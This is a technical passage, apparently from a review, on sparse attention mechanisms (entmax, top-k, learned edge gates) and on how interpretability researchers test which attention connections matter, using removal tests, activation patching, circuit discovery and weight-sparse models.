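The parameter α, which is greater than 1, controls how readily weights become zero. The threshold τ is the value that makes the weights sum to one. As α approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax.

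With α = 2, each weight is the score minus τ, or zero if the score is below τ. The scores in the example row are the logarithms of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which are 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. Here τ is 0.74, which gives weights of 0.64, 0.36, 0 and 0, so the head keeps two keys even though no one set k to 2. If all four scores were equal, each key would get a weight of 0.25. The word-counting head from the earlier example could therefore keep all 100 of its keys.

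Like top-k, entmax gives no gradient to a key whose weight is zero. But entmax shrinks a key's weight gradually to zero as its score falls to the threshold, so the output doesn't jump when the key leaves the set, as it can under top-k.

If a model trained with entmax keeps every key that has a positive weight, its output is the same as if it had kept all the keys. With softmax, dropping any key discards some attention weight. Duarte and colleagues tested how this affects two 1-billion-parameter models, one trained with softmax and one with entmax. In the sparse tests, the models selected whole pages of tokens. The table gives average RULER scores.

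| Context | Softmax, all tokens | Softmax, 1,024 tokens | Entmax, all tokens | Entmax, 1,024 tokens | Entmax, variable budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 46.4 | 45.1 | 56.1 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| 32,000 tokens | 34.7 | 8.8 | 38.5 | 36.2 | 41.2 |

At 32,000 tokens, a fixed budget of 1,024 keys lowered the softmax model's score by three quarters and the entmax model's very little. A fixed budget could still hurt the entmax model when a task needed many tokens. Its score for finding the most common words fell from 11.6 to 1.8 with a fixed budget, but was 12.6 with the variable budget. The softmax model was trained without a restriction, so the comparison shows the advantage of learning with exact zeros, but not that entmax is better than training with top-k.

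### What researchers have seen inside sparse models

DeepSeek's newer models depend even more on learned selection. DeepSeek trained *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) with sparse attention from scratch, without the dense warm-up that helped MiniMax. The model was released in September and has 552 billion parameters in its main network. In layers that use global attention, each query reads 512 selected entries and a window of recent tokens. Some layers select their own entries, and others reuse an earlier selection.

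This model has no dense version with the same parameters, so researchers can't measure how closely it matches one. DeepSeek compares the model's benchmark scores with those of other models, which differ in size, design and training data. These comparisons show that a model with this kind of attention can perform well, but not what its attention heads learned.

MiniMax's maps of the blocks selected by the scorer are the most direct evidence about heads. In both an early and a later layer, the scorer selected nearby blocks and the first block for all four groups of heads, then filled the remaining slots from a few distant regions. These regions differed between groups, and the pattern was sharper in the later layer. The scorer had therefore learned to rank blocks differently for different groups, although the maps don't show how each group used the selected tokens.

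*LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) examines one layer of another model while that model searches for a hidden line of text among distracting lines. As the model read the question, the scorer selected tokens from the task description and the hidden line far more often than tokens from the distracting lines. Within the hidden line, it favoured the search term and the answer. The heads could therefore attend to the relevant tokens, but a map of the selected tokens can't show which heads used them or whether the answer depended on them.

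*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) makes layers in DeepSeek-V3.2 share their token selections. With moderate sharing (labelled 1/4), scores on three long-context benchmarks fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. With the most extreme sharing (labelled 1/32), the score on LongBench v2 fell by 29.8 points, but by only 5.2 points in a version that also used distillation. Many layers can thus work with tokens chosen for another layer, but too much sharing lowers scores.

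These studies describe which keys the models select, or how changing the selection affects benchmark scores. None compares the same head in matched dense and sparse models to see whether it still has the same function. For the largest models trained under the restriction, the argument that little has changed inside is still based on benchmark scores.

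## Testing which attention connections matter by removing the rest

An attention edge is one connection from a query position to a key position in one head. If a model still works when each query keeps only 16 edges per head, it is tempting to conclude that those edges carry the computation. But the experiment observes the restricted model and the conclusion is about the dense one, so the inference needs five premises:

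1. The restricted model gives the same outputs as the dense model, not just an equally good score.
2. It arrives at them in the same way.
3. The information reached the answer through the kept edges, and not through earlier layers or cached keys and values that the restriction left intact.
4. No other set of the same size would have worked as well.
5. The kept set contains little that the model doesn't need.

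A successful top-k run can show that the outputs match. The other premises need separate tests.

### Sufficient and necessary sets

A set of connections is sufficient for a behaviour if keeping only those connections preserves it, and necessary if removing them destroys it. Researchers often look for a circuit, the set of heads, other components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) requires a circuit to be both sufficient and necessary, and says that circuits usually make up no more than 5 per cent of the model.

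An edge can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient, depending on how it combines with other edges. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes these combinations with logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two edges can supply the same information, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. In an AND gate, the model needs both edges, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. In an ADDER, the edges' contributions add up, so removing one weakens the behaviour without eliminating it.

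*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) gives a stricter standard than sufficiency, called completeness. A complete circuit includes every part that affects the behaviour in at least one partly disabled version of the model. It therefore includes backup edges, which matter only after another edge is removed and which a sufficient set can omit.

### An induction head with one or two keys

When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and copies that token into the prediction. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches "Aunt" again, which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally".

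Suppose an induction head at the second "Aunt" gives 0.55 of its attention to a sink, 0.40 to "Sally" and 0.05 to 98 other tokens combined. Suppose also that the part of each token's value that promotes "Sally" is 1 at "Sally" and 0 everywhere else.

| Keys the head can read | Output, deletion | Output, renormalisation |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| k = 1: the sink | 0 | 0 |
| k = 2: the sink and "Sally" | 0.40 | 0.42 |
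| All except the top 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The sink and a minor token | 0 | 0 |
| "Sally" and a minor token | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The copying depends on the head's second-ranked edge, so it fails when k = 1. When k = 2, the head's output is almost exactly right. A sweep over k shows this, but a researcher who tried only k = 1 might conclude that the copying depends on many weak edges.

Removing the top two edges stops the copying, so the pair is necessary for this head's output, but this doesn't show which of the two matters. Swapping out one edge at a time shows that the signal vanishes without "Sally" but survives without the sink, though under renormalisation it becomes two and a half times as strong as in the dense head. A random pair of tokens includes "Sally" only 2 per cent of the time, so nearly every random control of the same size fails.

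The rest of the model can affect whether cutting an edge changes the prediction. Suppose later layers predict "Sally" whenever the combined signal from all heads exceeds 0.2, and a second head also contributes 0.40. Cutting the "Sally" edge in either head alone then leaves the prediction unchanged, and only cutting both shows that the model was using those edges.

Induction also needs an earlier head to record at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". If researchers restrict only the later head, that record stays intact, so they could find that two edges are sufficient while missing an earlier edge that the later head needs in order to attend to "Sally".

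### Keeping a set and removing it

Michalak and Abreu ran both kinds of test on attention connections to a hidden sentence in RecurrentGemma-2B, which combines attention layers with recurrent ones. The model first processed the prompt normally. While it answered, they set some attention weights to zero and left the others unchanged, except in the last row of the table. Scores include partial credit.

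| Tokens available while the model answers | Score |
|---|---|
| All tokens in the attention window | 50.3% |
| Only the hidden sentence | 85.7% |
| Everything except the hidden sentence | 3.7% |
| Only the hidden sentence, with equal weights | 3.7% |

The edges to the hidden sentence are both sufficient and necessary by the usual standard. But the score rose by 35 points when the model could attend only to that sentence, so the other edges had been affecting the dense model's answers, mostly for the worse.

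The last row shows that even a list containing the right edges is not a full explanation. The model could read the same tokens as in the second row but still failed, because the weights no longer distinguished between them. Michalak and Abreu caution that equal weights were a crude choice. In the dense model, attention peaked on the exact token the model had to write next, and the peak probably moved along the sentence as the answer progressed.

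When the model could attend only to the hidden sentence while processing the prompt as well as while answering, the score fell from 85.7 to 18.2 per cent. The edges to that sentence were sufficient during the answer only because the model had already computed the cached keys and values with unrestricted attention.

A behaviour can also depend on many connections but break when only a few are disrupted. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models distinguish living from non-living things. Disrupting the 20 highest-ranked connections between model components brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four, although the circuits that could do the task alone were often large.

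A removal test needs a baseline because a broken model doesn't always score zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) removed the circuit for a particular prompt and kept the rest of the model. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the faithfulness score was then between 0.1 and 0.2. Random circuits scored the same, so these scores don't show that any of the behaviour remained.

### Filling the gap

When researchers remove attention heads' normal inputs, a model can fail because the information is gone or because later layers receive vectors unlike any that occurred in training. The result therefore depends partly on what researchers substitute for the removed inputs.

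*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) lists three replacements for a head's output: zeros, the head's average over a sample of prompts, or its output on another randomly chosen prompt. The paper describes the last, called resampling, as preferable because zeros and averages can put the model in a state that no real text would produce.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) show how much the choice can matter. They gave models example sentences, each followed by a made-up label for its class, such as "foo" or "bar", and then a new sentence to label. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. With rare words as labels, Qwen3-4B's margin was 1.13 nats.

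They then kept the 67 heads they had identified as the circuit and replaced the output of every other head at the final position. When the replacements were averages from ordinary text, the margin was −0.79 nats, about the same as with a random set of 67 heads (−0.83) or with no heads kept (−0.82).

With resampling from closely matched prompts and 12 more heads in the circuit, the margin fell by only 0.47 nats, compared with 0.98 for a random set of about the same size and 0.95 with no heads. The earlier, poorly chosen replacement had hidden this difference between the circuit and a random set.

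A larger, 189-head version of the circuit had a margin 1.26 nats higher than the intact model's, because the late heads it left out were, on balance, suppressing the right answer.

Deletion and renormalisation also treat the removed attention weight differently. Gemma-7B needs 226 keys under one and 7 under the other, so these counts can't measure how many edges carry information. Mudarisov and colleagues likewise note that needing only 7 keys doesn't show that the deleted positions were irrelevant.

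### Controls for a top-k experiment

Testing a range of k values reduces the risk of relying on an unrepresentative cut-off. A larger k can fail where a smaller one passed, so it is best to report both the smallest k that passes and the smallest k at and above which every tested value passes. For Qwen-2.5-7B on 1,024 tokens of Wikipedia text, with a 5 per cent loss tolerance, these were 45 and 47.

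Even a clear threshold doesn't show which edges are useful. Suppose K keys are useful and the attention ranking contains I errors, where an error is a pair in which a useless key scores at least as high as a useful one. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that keeping the K + I highest-scoring keys always includes every useful one. With three useful keys and five errors, keeping eight keys is enough, but five of them are useless.

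Comparing the top-k set with random sets of the same size tests whether the ranking matters. The random sets should differ from the top-k set only in rank, so they should come from the same head and include the sink if the top-k set does. They can't have the same attention mass, because the top k always have the most, but rescaling both kinds of set to the same total would keep their weights comparable.

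*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) applies such matching to whole heads in a vision-language model. One control used random heads from the same layers as the tested heads, and another also matched how strongly the heads attended to the image. For seven of the eight selections, removing the tested heads did more damage than removing any of 20 random sets of either kind.

The number of random sets limits the strength of the claim. With 20 random sets, a chosen set that is no different from them would still do the most damage about 5 per cent of the time. With 250 random sets, that chance falls to 0.4 per cent.

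A set of edges may rank highly partly by chance on the prompts used to find it, so Gao and Gao repeated their tests on fresh prompts. On these, removing the heads that read the labels lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing random heads raised it by 0.02.

Swapping a single kept edge for a removed one tests whether the kept edge was the better choice, since an edge's rank by score can differ from its effect on the output. These swaps remain informative at larger k. With k set to 128 or 256, Mirzanejad tried up to eight swaps in each of 72 combinations of model, k and prompt. In 39 of those combinations, at least one swap brought the output closer to the dense model's.

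### Choosing edges by their effect

Activation patching measures an edge's effect without leaving a gap. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, then copy an internal vector from one run into the other. For the induction head, the second prompt could mention Aunt Molly instead of Aunt Sally:

1. Run both prompts and store the value vectors at "Sally" and "Molly".
2. Run the "Sally" prompt again, but let this head read Molly's value through its 0.40 edge.
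3. Leave all attention weights and all other values unchanged.
4. Measure how far the prediction moves from "Sally" to "Molly".

After the edge is removed, the head's weights still sum to one and its output stays a normal size, so a change in the prediction is evidence that the edge carries the name. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, distinguishes two directions of copying between the original and altered runs. Copying from the altered run into the original shows which parts must stay intact, while the reverse shows which parts can restore the behaviour alone.

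Patching can also distinguish what a head reads at a token from why it attends to that token. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, the value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B carried 86 per cent of the effect. When they changed the class of one example sentence, the margin moved by 2.87 nats, and the keys at the label tokens in those layers carried 2.35 nats of that. So the values carried the labels, and the keys determined which labels the heads read. Top-k removes whole connections, so it can't make this distinction.

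As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class, a change that should not affect the answer, and the margin moved by only 0.08 nats. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls. It patches in activations from a prompt with the same rule but unrelated tokens, and it also patches random heads outside the circuit. An effect counts only if it is larger than the effects of both controls.

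Patching one edge at a time still misses backups, and it can detect only what differs between the two prompts. The "Sally" and "Molly" prompts both call for a name, so patching an edge that carries only that shared information would have no effect.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, choose edges jointly. They freeze the model and give each edge from component j to component i a mask zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1. Component i then receives

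Σⱼ [zⱼᵢyⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)ỹⱼ]

where yⱼ is component j's output on the original prompt and ỹⱼ its output on an altered one. Training adjusts the masks to keep the KL divergence from the full model small while pushing most masks to zero. Each mask learns in the presence of the others, so the method can take account of edges that substitute for each other or work together.

Two earlier methods choose edges more simply. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those whose effect is below a threshold, while edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once. On a task in which GPT-2 must work out who received an object, edge pruning found a circuit as faithful as the next-best method's, with 2.65 times fewer edges.

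These edges join components, such as the output of one head and the query input of another, whereas top-k removes edges between token positions. A circuit of this kind can contain an induction head without specifying which token the head reads, so the same circuit can apply to many texts. An edge between positions 40 and 75 has the same meaning only in prompts with the same layout.

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) ranks edges between positions by their estimated contribution to the residual stream. This avoids constructing altered prompts and is about 100 times faster than typical patching. For the example head, the ranking could put "Sally" above the sink, but someone would need to intervene on the edge to test this estimate.

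### Explaining why a head attended there

None of these methods explains why the head gave "Sally" a high score. Kamath and colleagues address this by writing the query and key positions' residual streams as sums of features, which are directions that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. The score is a product of the two streams, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

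score = Σₘ Σₙ (strength of query feature m) × (strength of key feature n) × (match between them in this head)

The sum also includes terms for the model's biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. In the Aunt Sally text, an important feature on the key side marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature in the score calculation of between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads, Claude stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead.

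They needed so many heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention weights of all the heads they weren't changing, fewer than half as many were enough. Compensation can make an edge look unnecessary in a removal test, because a later head can start reading the token when an earlier one stops. Freezing the other heads' attention weights would show how much the dense model had relied on the edge.

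The explanation covers attention scores, but attention weights depend on the differences between scores. A feature that adds 3 to every position's score accounts for much of each score but doesn't change the weights. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't automatically find why a head passed over other positions. Top-k has the opposite limitation, since it shows which positions scored highest but not why.

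The token at the end of an edge can also be misleading. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head that put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" on an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position, and the later head tends to link places that don't belong together. When "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast", the attention fell to 0.08. A retained set would list the word "a" without showing that the position held information about Zambia.

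### One function spread over several heads

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a model spreads one attention function over several heads, each of which also takes part in other functions. If this is true, the keys that any one head keeps reflect only part of the function, mixed with parts of others.

Suppose three heads each give 0.4 of their attention to a shared token and 0.6 to a token of their own, and all copy what they read in the same way. Together they give the shared token 1.2 and each of the others 0.6, so the shared token receives the most attention overall even though it ranks second in every head. If each head keeps only its top token (k = 1) and the rest are deleted, the shared token's total falls to zero and the others stay at 0.6. Inspecting the heads one by one would suggest that they have three unrelated functions.

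Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for superposition by training a replacement for an attention layer with 100,000 features, each of which could move information using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features became harder to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues consider this moderate evidence of superposition and describe the work as preliminary.

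The function may also span layers. In another of their tests, one set of features trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate sets to reach the same error. Averaging retained sets over the heads of one layer would miss a function that spans layers.

An attention head can have several functions. Luger and colleagues describe one that links the two tokens of a year, the parts of a long word, or successive line breaks. If we find that an edge matters for one of these functions, we learn little about the head's role in the others.

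Gao and Gao found about 90 heads that read the labels in Qwen3-4B. No single head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, and disabling the most important one lowered the answer's margin by only 0.09. A test that restricts one head at a time could therefore make every one of them look unimportant, even though disabling 17 of the 20 main readers together lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Amplifying the remaining three fourfold only reduced that loss to 0.46 nats, because the other heads supplied information that the three lacked.

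### What a top-k result can report

Once the input, the rule for handling the remaining weights, and the tolerance are fixed, top-k attention can give a list of candidate edges. This list is usually long. In a model with 1,024 heads, k = 16 leaves about 16 million edges in a text of 1,000 tokens, including more than 16,000 for the last token alone. Removal tests and swaps can then narrow the candidates for a particular prediction.

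Removal tests do not necessarily identify a single set of important connections. Bhaskar and colleagues found two circuits for evaluating logical expressions in CodeLlama-13B, one from prompts with instructions and one from prompts with examples. Each also worked well on the other kind of prompt, yet more than a third of the smaller circuit's edges were missing from the larger one. Mirzanejad found a similar result for edges between tokens in tests with four keys. Where a better set existed, a greedy search that made one swap at a time reached the best set in 42 per cent of cases in SmolLM2, 69 per cent in Gemma and 25 per cent in Qwen, and ended with a different set in the rest.

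A claim about the model's general behaviour needs many inputs, because even a pattern that seems consistent can fail on some of them. For example, one head links the two tokens of a year, with an edge from "776" to "1" in 1776. Luger and colleagues tested this head on every year from 1000 to 1999, all of which the model splits in the same way, and found that it attended strongly only up to 1986.

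## Fixed k compared with learned sparsity for explaining a model

A top-k run gives a long list of candidate edges, because every head keeps k keys for every query even when fewer would be enough. Training the model further with a penalty on every edge it keeps can shorten the list. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) used this method on two trained language models in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and they argue that it suits explanation better than a fixed k.

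### A gate for every edge

The method gives each edge a gate that is either open or closed:

1. For query i and key j, the head turns their dot product into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−qᵢ · kⱼ)), and opens the gate at random with that probability.
2. The head computes ordinary softmax weights over all visible keys and multiplies each weight by its gate, 1 or 0. It doesn't rescale the rest, so closing a gate is a deletion.
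3. The probabilities of all the gates add up to the expected number of edges, which training pushes down.
4. Training must also keep the next-token loss at or below a target τ, set close to the original model's loss.

The last two steps combine into one quantity for the model to minimise:

expected edges + λ(loss − τ)

The multiplier λ automatically grows while the loss is above the target, so that prediction takes priority, and shrinks while the loss is below it, so that the penalty closes more edges. Draye and colleagues also penalised the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which made training more stable.

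The random draw that sets each gate to 0 or 1 has no gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth approximation instead. A closed gate therefore still gets a gradient and can open again, whereas a key that top-k drops gets none.

The gate and the softmax use the same dot product, so they rank the keys in the same order. If each gate opened if and only if its probability passed one half, every query would keep its highest-scoring keys, as under top-k, but the number kept would vary between queries and could be zero. Adding the same amount to every dot product changes every gate's probability but leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

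| Dot product | Attention weight | Chance that the gate is open | Chance after subtracting 10 from every dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.0001 |
| −2 | 0.19 | 0.12 | under 0.0001 |
| −6 | 0.12 | 0.002 | under 0.0001 |
| Expected edges | | 1.83 | 0.003 |

In the last column the head reads almost nothing, although its softmax weights are the same as before. A dense head with nothing to read puts its attention on a sink instead. The gated GPT-2 mostly stopped doing this. Its attention to the first token appears mainly in the first three of the 12 layers and is close to zero from the sixth onwards, whereas in the original model it stays high through the later layers.

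### Two models with very few edges

Draye and colleagues retrained all the parameters of GPT-2, but for OLMo-7B they trained only small additions to the weight matrices. Training on a single processor took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo-7B. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others, assuming that the percentages count only the positions each query can see.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
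|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Context length in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Final loss | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Edges still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Active edges per query in each head | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| Edges that k = 1 would keep | 3.1% | 0.39% |

The average GPT-2 head has edges for at most about one query in 14, while OLMo's heads average slightly more than one edge per query. Both averages double if the percentages refer to the full square table of queries and keys. OLMo also kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks.

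The percentage of edges kept means little without the context length. In a preliminary test, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters kept about 0.4 per cent of its edges in contexts of 8,192 tokens. That is about 16 edges per query in each head, a typical value of k. On two tests of finding hidden text, this model scored 0.919 and 0.922, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for a dense model with the same extra training.

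Draye and colleagues tested whether the sparser models were easier to explain. They used activation patching to rank heads and edges by their effect on an answer, then counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. GPT-2 had to work out who received an object and to complete a year later than one already mentioned. OLMo had a longer version of the first task and had to fill in an argument name in a program's documentation. Across these tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. On a simpler task, copying the next letter of a repeated string, the number of heads GPT-2 needed fell from 61 to 9, and those nine had the regular pattern of induction heads.

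Retraining cut the number of active attention edges in GPT-2 about 450-fold, far more than it shrank any circuit. Most edges in a dense head carry almost no weight and were never part of a circuit, so removing them can't make the circuits smaller. Since the circuits did shrink, some of the computation must have moved into fewer edges and heads.

Two choices may inflate the difference. The dense models had none of the extra training, so some of the difference could come from that training rather than the gates. For each model, the paper also reports the smaller of two circuits, one found by replacing the removed parts with zeros and the other by replacing them with averages.

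Draye and colleagues also studied the connections between features, using cross-layer transcoders trained on both versions of GPT-2. A cross-layer transcoder replaces the feed-forward layers and breaks their output into features, each of which can contribute to several later layers. The researchers traced which attention edges carried one feature's influence on another. Over ten prompts, it took 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of that influence in the sparse model. Analysing one prompt in the sparse model took minutes instead of hours, because a closed edge has exactly zero influence and needs no calculation.

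For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80 per cent of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty heads in the dense model. All five heads in the sparse model read from the word "large" and wrote to the last position.

Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent how a model computes its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model whose workings were known in advance, a transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step connections that gave the same output. The direct route from "large" to "small" has this one-step form, so it needs a test that doesn't depend on the transcoder. The patching results don't use transcoders, so this objection doesn't affect them.

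### Three objections to a fixed k

Draye and colleagues argue that too small a k harms the model and that the best k is hard to find. Their main objection is that top-k doesn't let different heads keep different numbers of keys depending on the context. They don't test these claims, since they compare against the original dense models and not against a top-k version.

Keeping 10 to 15 keys per query can be enough for a dense model on multiple-choice benchmarks, even without retraining. This finding is compatible with the first objection because those experiments kept many more edges than the gated GPT-2 does. In a 64-token text, k = 10 keeps 29 per cent of all edges, 130 times as many as the gated model. Even k = 1 keeps 14 times as many, so no whole number of keys per query can match the gated model's 0.22 per cent at that length.

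For OLMo, however, k = 1 would keep slightly fewer edges than the gates did, so the number of edges alone doesn't rule out top-k. But k = 1 gives every query one key, so it can't give one query twenty keys and the next nineteen none. It is unknown whether OLMo could learn to work at k = 1.

Mudarisov and colleagues found with Gemma-7B that the harm from applying a small k to a trained model also depends on whether the remaining weights are rescaled. The gated models don't rescale them, but because they train with the gates, they can learn larger values to compensate for the missing weight. A fair comparison would let the top-k model adapt through training too.

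Choosing k is difficult because a larger k doesn't always give a better score and the right k changes with the text. But the gated method also requires choosing a loss target. A strict target slows training, while a loose one lets the predictions get worse. Draye and colleagues allowed the loss to rise by about 0.6 per cent for GPT-2 and 2 per cent for OLMo. Researchers could similarly choose the smallest k that keeps the loss within a target. The advantage of the gates is that training can keep more edges where they lower the loss most, whereas a single k has to be large enough for the head that needs the most keys.

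The third objection has the most evidence behind it. Heads in BERT-base differed about a hundredfold in how many keys they needed, so no single k suits them all. Researchers can solve this without gates by setting a different k for each head or by keeping enough keys to cover a fixed share of the attention. But neither method lets a head keep no keys, which matters most for explaining a model. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so even k = 1 gives 144 edges per token, while the gated model averages about ten.

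Researchers could test how much of the simplification depends on the gates by training two copies of GPT-2 to the same loss, one with gates and one with a small k, and comparing their circuits. Without this test, the case for learned sparsity is strong for very short lists of edges but unproven at the 10 or 20 keys per query where top-k already works.

### Sparse attention and influential words

People hoped that sparse attention would be easier to explain even before these models existed. If a classifier gives weight to only three positions, it seems to have based its decision on the three words at those positions. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this inference on three text classification tasks. Two classified reviews as positive or negative, and one classified messages by topic. The researchers used recurrent networks and Transformers,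 with softmax and with alternatives that set some weights to exactly zero.

The attention they studied acts on internal states, one for each position, rather than on the words themselves, and an encoder has mixed information between positions before the attention is applied. To measure the mixing, they calculated how much each input word influenced each state, and then the entropy of that influence on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence).

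| Model | Film reviews (IMDb) | Topics (20News) | Sentences from reviews (SST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent, sparse | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparse | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Every state depended on many words, so even a short list of positions involved many words. Sparse attention lowered this spread slightly in five of the six comparisons, but by no more than about one standard deviation.

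Meister and colleagues also found that as attention got sparser, it agreed less well with the measured influence of the input words, at least on the film reviews. They suggest that a model under pressure to attend to few positions may spread information over more of its internal states. One piece of their evidence is doubtful. They report that influence became more dispersed over the input words as attention got sparser, but they print a negative correlation between dispersion and the sparsity setting, which would imply the opposite because they define higher settings as sparser. They also mention that another group found sparse attention helpful using a different measure.

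The circuit experiments use patching and feature analysis to follow information through the layers, so they don't have to assume that the state at a word's position stands for that word. They also show that sparsity can simplify a model, since the gated models have smaller circuits. But they don't justify reading an explanation directly from the attention weights.

Mixing also limits how much a top-k list can explain, even at k = 1. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 can each read a different position, so a token can draw on 13 positions after one layer, including its own, and 169 after two, which is more than a 64-token text contains. The gated GPT-2 averages less than one edge per token in each layer, counting all 12 heads, so one can often list every route by which a word could have reached the answer. This is a gain over 2021, but it comes from closing edges in every layer, and a single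 sparse attention step on top of a dense encoder wouldn't provide it.

### Fewer heads, neurons or weights

Sparsity can also apply to parts of a model other than its edges. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on simple children's stories and used extra learned weights to rank the neurons and head outputs in each layer, letting only the top k pass. This restricts what a layer can contribute but not which tokens a head can read. The limit applied only during training, alongside an unrestricted copy of the same computation, and the finished model ran as an ordinary transformer.

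Ferrao and colleagues then used the edge-removal method ACDC to find the circuit that identifies who received an object. The "local" version selected active units separately in each layer, while the "global" version selected all of them in a first pass through the whole model. The unrestricted model's circuit had 79 edges.

| Units allowed (k) | Circuit edges, local | Circuit edges, global |
|---|---|---|
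| 8 | 36 | 70 |
| 4 | 30 | 41 |
| 2 | 54 | 30 |
| 1 | 36 | 38 |

Every restricted model had a smaller circuit, but a tighter limit didn't reliably give a smaller one. The models also got worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising 13 to 22 per cent, from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97. Part of the reduction in circuit size may reflect weaker performance, because ACDC used the same threshold for every model, and a model that did the task less decisively would have kept fewer edges. The average size of the weights also rose, which Ferrao and colleagues read as a sign that the models became more specialised without becoming sparser overall.

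Better-controlled evidence comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given accuracy. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit severely damaged it.

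The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early feed-forward layer detects quotation marks and classifies each as single or double. A later attention head uses the detection signal as its key and the classification as its value, so the last position receives the type of the opening mark and predicts the same one.

Another of these circuits shows that a head can be easy to explain even if it has many edges. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model measures how deeply a list is nested. One head has nearly constant scores, so it gives every token about the same attention and averages a signal that is present only at opening brackets. A second head checks whether the average passes a threshold. The first head's attention is about as dense as possible, but one sentence fully explains it. Top-k with a small k would break this head for the same reason that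 it breaks exact counting. Under a penalty on edges, this head would count as the most complicated possible, which would push the model towards some other method.

Weight sparsity also seems to make individual weights easier to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

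A small circuit can also misrepresent the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on sentences from simple stories and again found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, with weaker results on the third. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, although there was no reason to expect the model to contain one. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

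In one circuit for the sensible task, the search removed the attention pattern. The head attends strongly to the name in the intact model, but in the circuit it attends equally to every position. It still works because the only value signals left are ones that respond to names. Someone reading that circuit would conclude that where the head attends doesn't matter.

Drori replaced removed parts with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which Drori thinks might have given more faithful circuits. His criticism is of the search, not of sparse training, but it also applies to any claim that rests on circuit size alone, including the claim that gated attention gives circuits with up to 97 times fewer edges. Draye and colleagues ranked parts one at a time instead of optimising a whole circuit for the task, which makes a spurious circuit less likely, but they didn't run a nonsense task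 as a control.

### Whether a retrained model explains the original

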